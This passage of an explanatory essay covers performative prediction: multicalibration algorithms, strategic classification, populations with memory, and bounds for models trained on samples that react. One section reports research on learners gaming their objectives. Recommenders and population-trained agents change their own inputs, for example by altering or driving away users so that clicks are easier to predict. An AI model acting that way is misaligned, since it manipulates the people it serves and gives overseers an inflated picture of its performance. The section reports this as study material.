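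K29 is this recipe with one particular learner, and other learners can do better. Hedge, which gives more weight to tests with larger past errors, has a bound on total error proportional to √(T log m) after T rounds with m tests, compared with √(mT) for K29. With 1,000 tests and 100,000 rounds, Hedge lowers the bound on average error from 0.10 to about 0.012.

The recipe also speeds up an older algorithm called unbiased prediction. In round t, that algorithm took about t² steps to find a suitable distribution, so T rounds took at least on the order of T³ steps. Farina and Perdomo substitute a recent solver whose running time depends only on the logarithm of the required precision. The total number of steps then grows roughly in proportion to T, and the guarantee stays the same.

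The recipe still works when outcomes arrive late, because some learners can handle delayed feedback. A doctor who predicts five-year survival, for example, has to keep making new forecasts before the earlier outcomes are known. With delays, the bound on the total error becomes proportional to √(T + total delay). If every outcome in a run of 100,000 rounds arrives 1,000 rounds late, the bound is about 22 times higher than with immediate outcomes.

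Farina and Perdomo also prove a converse, that any efficient multicalibrated forecaster yields an efficient way to carry out the third instruction. That step is therefore unavoidable, but it now takes little computation. The remaining task is learning over the tests, which is the same kind of problem that makes auditing hard. Hedge has to update every test on its list, so it couldn't handle the trillion rules of the school district. Some infinite collections are easier. For example, polynomials of a fixed degree are linear in their coefficients, so gradient descent can serve as the learner.

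Building a multicalibrated forecaster out of ordinary calibrated ones is less promising. A developer could run a separate calibrated forecaster for each combination of group memberships, but 20 overlapping groups can have over a million combinations. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that a natural class of such constructions needs exponentially many copies of the calibrated forecaster in the worst case, even when the features completely determine the outcome.

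### Which improvements survive feedback

The 2026 recipe lets outcomes depend on the distribution of forecasts, but not on the forecast that the forecaster draws from it. This restriction doesn't matter for yes-or-no outcomes and tests that are continuous in the forecast, because a single forecast then satisfies the third instruction and the forecaster doesn't need to draw one. People may then react to the forecast however they like, and Perdomo's conversion to a batch predictor applies. With Hedge in place of K29, his bound for 1,000 tests and 100,000 cases falls from about 0.14 to 0.05.

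The restriction matters for discontinuous tests and for forecasts of several quantities at once, because the solver may then return a distribution over many forecasts. If people react to the one that the forecaster draws, the outcome can depend on the draw, and the proof fails. The proof still holds if the forecaster publishes the whole distribution and people react to that.

Two other results in the paper are further from the performative setting. One covers lenders who must grant a loan to learn whether the customer would repay it, but it assumes that outcomes are settled before the forecast. The other is an algorithm for omniprediction with several possible outcomes. It compares decision rules on the outcomes that occurred, so it doesn't show what would have happened under another rule.

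Deterministic predictors are harder to transfer because, under feedback, Noarov and Roth's method has no fixed average outcome to estimate. One possible adaptation is to search for a self-fulfilling forecast instead. For one kind of case, the developer publishes 0.5 for a while, then moves up if the event happens more often than forecast and down if it happens less often, halving the interval each time. If the response is continuous, seven halvings locate a self-fulfilling forecast to within 0.01, given enough cases at each step to tell which way to move.

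The two bank examples show the limits of this idea. For the bank that the government rescues, the search approaches 0.5 without finding an accurate forecast, because none exists. For the bank with two accurate forecasts, the search starts at the alarm level and climbs to 0.98, so every forecast it publishes causes a run.

A model of the response suits the deterministic methods better. The probability p*(x, d) stays the same whatever anyone publishes, so a developer can treat the case and the decision as the features of an ordinary static problem and use data from a randomized trial. Performative OI then becomes a fixed list of tests, which the 2026 methods can handle. Performative decision OI does not become such a list, because each derived rule depends on the model's probabilities for all k decisions, while these tests use only the forecast for the decision the case received.

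## Feedback that changes people and not only outcomes

The probability p*(x, d) stays the same regardless of what anyone decides only if decisions change neither the mix of cases nor what people's features reveal about them. This is the assumption of outcome performativity. Both alternatives to loss minimization use it, though calibration needs it less than omniprediction does.

Kim and Perdomo illustrate the assumption with schools. A warning about a pupil may change whether the pupil graduates, but it can't change the pupil's past test scores. Even here, the assumption is most likely to hold for a single forecast. If the warning leads to tutoring that raises this year's scores, next year's forecast will use features that this year's forecast changed.

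The assumption fails when people know which features lead to the prediction they want and can change those features. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) point out that loan applicants change how they use their credit cards and job applicants tailor their CVs to the software that reads them. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books in a household to predict pupils' success. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe a patient who exaggerates symptoms before leaving hospital so that a model will rate the patient high risk and trigger follow-up care. Computer scientists call the study of such behaviour strategic classification, and Kim and Perdomo state that their framework doesn't cover it.

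### A perfect model that recommends the wrong rule

The middle step of Kim and Perdomo's proof uses M(f) ≤ M(h), which means that the model predicts no higher loss for its derived rule f than for any benchmark rule h. This step is valid only if both losses are averages over the same cases.

Suppose a news site chooses between a sensational and a sober lead story. Loyal readers click on the sensational story with probability 0.9 and on the sober one with probability 0.8. For casual readers the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. Half the readers are loyal at first, and they stay if the site always leads with sober stories. If it always leads with sensational ones, loyal readers leave until they make up a tenth of the readership.

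| Readership | Click rate, sensational lead | Click rate, sober lead |
|---|---|---|
| Half loyal | 65% | 55% |
| One tenth loyal | 45% | 35% |

If the goal is clicks, a model that predicts all four probabilities exactly recommends the sensational story for every reader. Once the readership has adjusted, 45% of readers click. With the benchmark rule of always leading with the sober story, 55% would have clicked. The rule derived from the model is ten percentage points worse, although the model's predictions are correct for every reader.

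Calibration tests on each type of reader would not reveal the problem, because loyal readers still click on sensational stories 90% of the time and casual readers 40%. A developer who compared the overall click rate with the predicted 65% would notice the change, but only after the loyal readers had left. A randomized trial would not have predicted it either, because the site shows a mixture of stories during the trial and the developer sees only the readership that the mixture attracts. The site has to run the rules one at a time to learn which readers each would keep, which the trial was meant to avoid.

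Universal adaptability, which protects a model against outside changes in the population, doesn't help here. The developer could train for both readerships in the table, and the guarantee would then hold for each row. The developer would correctly conclude that the sensational story gets more clicks in either row. But the site's choice is between 45% in the lower row and 55% in the upper one, and the guarantee doesn't cover comparisons between rows. Kim and Perdomo say that it applies only to shifts defined in advance, independently of the decision rule. They add that if predictions affect both features and outcomes, it isn't obvious to them what fixed property of the world one should model.

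Strategic behaviour can also change how a feature relates to the outcome. Suppose 100 loan applicants have long payment records and 90% of them repay, while 100 have short records and 60% repay. The lender approves only long records, so 50 applicants with short records make theirs look long without becoming safer. Of the 150 applicants who now appear to have long records, 90 + 30 = 120 repay, so the repayment rate falls from 90% to 80%. Universal adaptability reweights the kinds of applicant but keeps the repayment probability for each kind fixed, so it can't represent this change.

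### How much of the calibration guarantee survives

The bound for forecasts published during training holds even if the population changes. In Perdomo's version of the online problem, an opponent sees the forecasting rule and then picks both the features and the outcome. Applicants who rearrange their finances to suit the rule are a weaker form of this opponent, so the forecasts they receive still pass the tests on average.

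Perdomo relies on the fixed population to convert the online algorithm into a predictor for new cases, which draws one of the stored forecasting functions at random for each case. The proof assumes that the people who receive forecasts from a given function are like those who received them in training. That is reasonable if people react only after seeing their forecast. But loan applicants prepare before they apply, without knowing which function the lender will draw, so they may prepare for the whole mixture of functions.

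The argument still works if the lender draws one function, uses it for everybody and waits for people to adjust to it. The data then come from the distribution that this function alone produces, and averaging over the functions gives the same bound as before. Farina and Perdomo's definition of a stable mixture also pairs each model with the data that it alone produces, so a company that switches models for every applicant may not satisfy the definition.

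### Learners that gain by changing their own inputs

The news site lost its loyal readers by accident, but a learner can also be rewarded for changing its audience. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing users so that they are easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for any change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift may be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it warns about.

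Their main claim was that the training procedure determines whether a learner exploits such a shift, even when the loss stays the same. They tested this with two very simple problems.

In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero, under squared error. Ignoring any effect on later rounds, the best prediction for each is zero. But if the prediction for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number has no variance in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected error and removes the other number's variance from the next round's. Over time, this lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

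In the second problem, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to value only the current reward, so it should defect.

Ordinary gradient methods almost never exploited the shift in either problem. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed present performance to make later rounds easier. This happened even when replacement was based on performance in a single round. A learner that makes this sacrifice now probably made it in the previous round too, so it tends to have a high reward when selection happens.

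Q-learning also failed in three of five runs, even though none of the five had an outer layer of training, so selection wasn't the only cause. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action. The agents in the three failed runs kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, although they were supposed to care only about the present.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one to arrive. This brought the behaviour close to that of ordinary training in both problems, with some exceptions. In one setting with ten learners, for example, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

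Another simulation modeled a news recommender. Showing users a topic always increased their interest in it, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. At equal accuracy, recommenders from population-based training caused more change than the others only when accuracy was above 60%. Rotating the learners did not work in this simulation.

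These experiments used toy environments with the feedback built in, so they don't show how strongly real recommenders change their users. Later theory, such as Oesterheld and colleagues' analysis of policy gradients, supports the point about training. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models the loss of users more directly. In its model, each group of users has a fixed data distribution, but the groups' shares of the population change with the predictor's accuracy for each group.

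A performative omnipredictor trained on one randomized trial gets no reward for changing its audience, but its guarantee doesn't limit such changes. Managers could also bring the incentive back through the ordinary practice of choosing rules by their results. Suppose the news site derives rules for 20 different losses, tries each for a month and keeps the one whose clicks were easiest to predict. It could end up with a rule that succeeds by driving away unpredictable readers, for the same reason that population-based training did.

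### Populations with a memory

Loyal readers may leave gradually after the site changes its lead story. To describe gradual reactions, Brown and colleagues let the new data distribution depend on both the deployed model and the previous distribution. In one of their examples, a share δ of the population reacts to the current model in each round, while the rest of the data stay the same. In another, some groups learn about new models later than others, so they react to old ones.

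Memory makes retraining less stable. In their simplest case, a model publishes a number θ, and the outcome is

1 + εd + εθ,

where d is the previous outcome. Retraining sets θ equal to the latest outcome, so each round multiplies the distance between successive forecasts by 2ε. It converges if ε is below 0.5. Without the term εd, it would converge for any ε below 1.

This happens because effects accumulate. If the developer leaves θ unchanged, the outcome settles at (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), so raising θ by one point raises the outcome by ε/(1 − ε) points in the long run. At ε = 0.6, that is 1.5 points, compared with an immediate effect of 0.6. A short pilot study could therefore make feedback look weak enough for retraining when it is actually too strong.

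For smooth, strongly convex losses and weak enough feedback, Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable pair, meaning a population that has stopped changing and a model with the lowest loss on that population. They also prove that stable and optimal pairs are close together when feedback is weak. Instead of retraining every round, a developer can wait for the population to settle each time. When some groups react late, this takes about as many rounds of deployment but fewer rounds of training.

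*State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) studies people whose data follow a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The deployed model controls the chain, and the data gradually approach their long-run distribution.

Farina and Perdomo's guarantee also covers populations with memory. Because it applies to mixtures of models, it avoids the computational difficulty of finding a single stable model. They cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is PPAD-complete when feedback is too strong for the retraining theorem, even if the loss is well behaved and the response has no jumps. The class PPAD includes the problem of computing equilibria in games, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for its hardest problems.

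But a stable policy may not be the news site's best one in the long run. When a tenth of readers are loyal, the sensational story gets 45% and the sober one 35%, so always leading with sensational stories is stable. Based on its current readers, the site has no reason to switch, although switching would eventually win more clicks.

### Planning for the population

Reinforcement learning can account for the loss of readers by modeling the site's problem as a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and also changes the state, here the mix of readers. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that basic performative prediction is a special case without memory, and that the version with memory is closer to the general problem. An algorithm that gives enough weight to future clicks could learn to lead with sober stories.

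With the same foresight, a system judged on prediction accuracy could learn to get rid of readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues note that reinforcement learning normally encourages a system to change its inputs when that raises its reward. The reward then has to specify which changes in the audience are acceptable. In performative reinforcement learning, the environment's rules may also change in response to the deployed policy, so a policy that was best in the old environment may not be best in the one it creates.

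Brown and colleagues chose to study retraining because it is simpler than reinforcement learning and companies already use it. They observe that retraining only exploits the developer's current knowledge and never explores. A developer who only retrains therefore can't discover that a different readership would be better.

### Learning from a sample that has reacted

Developers often try a model on a few people before releasing it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model trained on such a sample will work when the sample, the wider population or both react to the model. Their theory allows people's features to change, and allows the response to depend on previous data as well as on the model. It requires the response to vary continuously with both, and the loss to be strongly convex and satisfy a smoothness condition.

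One of their bounds covers a model that developers repeatedly retrain on the same sample of people, who react to its forecasts, and then apply to a population that hasn't reacted. The bound contains a term that grows with m/n, the share of the sample that changes in response to forecasts. For a fixed number of retraining rounds, a larger sample brings the bound to zero only if this share also shrinks to zero. In the earlier sample bounds for calibration and omniprediction, more cases always reduced the error. With strong feedback, the m/n term also grows exponentially with the number of retraining rounds.

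The worst case for a model released to everyone is that people in the trial sample respond to its forecasts in ways that make them come true, while the wider population responds in ways that make them wrong. For example, if a navigation app were tested in San Francisco, drivers there might follow its advice in a way that confirms its forecasts, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite. The app would then look accurate in the trial but fail after its wider release.

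Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the theory with German labour market records. In a sample of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 had at least one feature change within 14 days. Treating these changes as reactions to forecasts, they calculate with 95% confidence that the model's logarithmic loss on the wider population exceeds its loss on the sample by at most about 0.3. Of this, 0.29 comes from the 3% who changed and 0.01 from ordinary sampling error. The bound is loose, since always forecasting 50% has a loss of only 0.69. The records also contain no forecasts, so the exercise shows how the formula behaves but doesn't measure how strongly job seekers react.

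They conclude that changing the world trades off against learning from it, because their bounds grow as an agency assigns more people to job training. Since the bounds are upper limits, their growth weakens the guarantee but doesn't show that the model gets worse. They recommend releasing the original model, which has the tightest guarantee, and using the later data to estimate how many people will react.

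### What the narrow assumption buys

Kim and Perdomo accept that outcome performativity is restrictive but argue that it is worth assuming. Without any assumption about how the distribution responds, finding an optimal rule would require searching every rule in the class. If the population stays fixed, a developer can get near-optimal decisions however strongly or abruptly outcomes react.

Holding features fixed while allowing sudden responses suits the bank with two accurate forecasts, because its loan book is already on record when the forecast appears and depositors react suddenly. A theory that allowed features to change but required a continuous response would exclude the bank run, which is the reaction that matters most. The approach is less suitable for a lender whose applicants gradually adjust their records, because their features change and the response may well be smooth.

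Developers can sometimes make the assumption more accurate by leaving out features that are easy to fake, or by using values recorded before anyone knew about the model. The news site could also define the outcome as a reader clicking today and still visiting a month later. The outcome would then account for current readers who leave, and a randomized trial could measure this. The trial still couldn't show which new readers each rule would attract.
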